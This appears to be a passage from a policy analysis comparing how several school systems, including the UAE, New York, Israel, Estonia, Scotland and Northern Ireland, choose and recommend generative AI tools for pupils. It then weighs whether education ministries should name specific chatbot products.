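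According to the foreword, leaving everything to schools had not worked well. Teachers largely had to work out AI for themselves, which the EIS considers risky and a barrier to consistent use. The Scottish Government therefore provides a list of guides, courses and teaching packs that it has vetted. These help teachers decide whether a chatbot suits a lesson, but the list doesn't name specific chatbots.

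Northern Ireland lets schools choose their own AI tools, but its approach still resembles the UAE's. The Northern Ireland Department of Education's *Guidance for education professionals on the use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) strongly recommends two tools, Copilot and Gemini. Schools get both through their central IT service, and staff must complete training before they receive a licence.

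In explaining its recommendation, the department says that the Education Authority, which runs services for schools, has assessed the data protection risks of both products. It also says that both work within a school's existing access permissions and that neither company uses data from the school's system to train its models. Schools can choose another tool, but they must consider whether they need their own assessment, and they have to do one if the tool will handle personal data.

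The circular sets no single starting age. It refers to the age groups authorised for each tool, but teachers have to look those up elsewhere.

### The policies side by side

A dash in the table means that the point is unconfirmed.

| School system | Who chooses the tools | When pupils may start | Who holds the data contract | Are effects measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | The ministry for government schools; private schools have more room | Age 13 and Grade 7 | — | No plan announced for the twelve tools |
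| New York | The city | Grade 9, in pilots; earlier for some exceptions | The city | A review of the ban and pilots is under way |
| Los Angeles | The district, which currently allows none | No use this school year | None needed for pupils at present | A policy review and a survey |
| Israel | The ministry | Grade 4 | The ministry for its own chatbots; — for other tools | — |
| Estonia | The national programme | Grade 10 | The national programme | Effect on learning — |
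| Scotland | Mostly schools and local authorities | — | — | — |
| Northern Ireland | Schools, with two tools recommended | Depends on the tool | The central IT service for those two; otherwise the school | Schools should review their own policies |

Almost every school system is weakest in the last column. New York has the best chance to fill it, because each high school may run pilots in at most five classes and can compare them with similar classes outside the pilot. The city has promised to evaluate the pilots but has not said whether it will make that comparison.

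### Should a ministry name products?

The best reason to name products is that people then know which ones they can use. Matt Alonzo, who teaches mathematics and computer science in St. Louis, told Education Week (2026) that schools create a barrier for pupils when they don't make clear which tools are allowed. Teachers and pupils then fall back on general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose age limits exclude some pupils. Axios' *Confusing school AI policies leave families guessing* (2025) found that parents and pupils were unsure whether using AI was cheating or a skill they should learn.

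Listing tools by name only partly helps parents. From the name "Gemini" alone, a mother can't tell whether her twelve-year-old may use it, through which account or for which part of the homework. She may even assume her child can use a listed tool whose maker doesn't accept children, such as Claude. New York's list of pilots is more helpful because it gives a purpose and a time limit for each tool, in only one line per product.

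Lists also go out of date. Northern Ireland's circular begins with a warning that it reflects the technology on the day of publication, and Scotland vouches for its resources only as of the time it published them. The UAE's guide named "ChatGPT 5" after OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6. Guidance that names no tools also ages, though less visibly. Northern Ireland's new circular replaces one on acceptable use of the internet from 2007, the year the first iPhone came out. A ministry can keep its list online, with a date beside each entry, and refer readers to it in the printed guide.

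The more serious objection is that people read a list as an endorsement. A parent who sees Suno in a ministry's guide will reasonably assume that the ministry has checked what the company does with children's recordings. The company also gains customers, and schools may never try an equally good rival that isn't on the list.

A ministry can answer the first part of that objection by publishing what it checked, as Northern Ireland does in outline for Copilot and Gemini. If it has checked nothing, it should say that the listed tools are only examples. The commercial advantage is harder to remove, because even a careful list favours the companies on it. If the ministry published its criteria and let any company apply, the others would at least have a chance to be listed.
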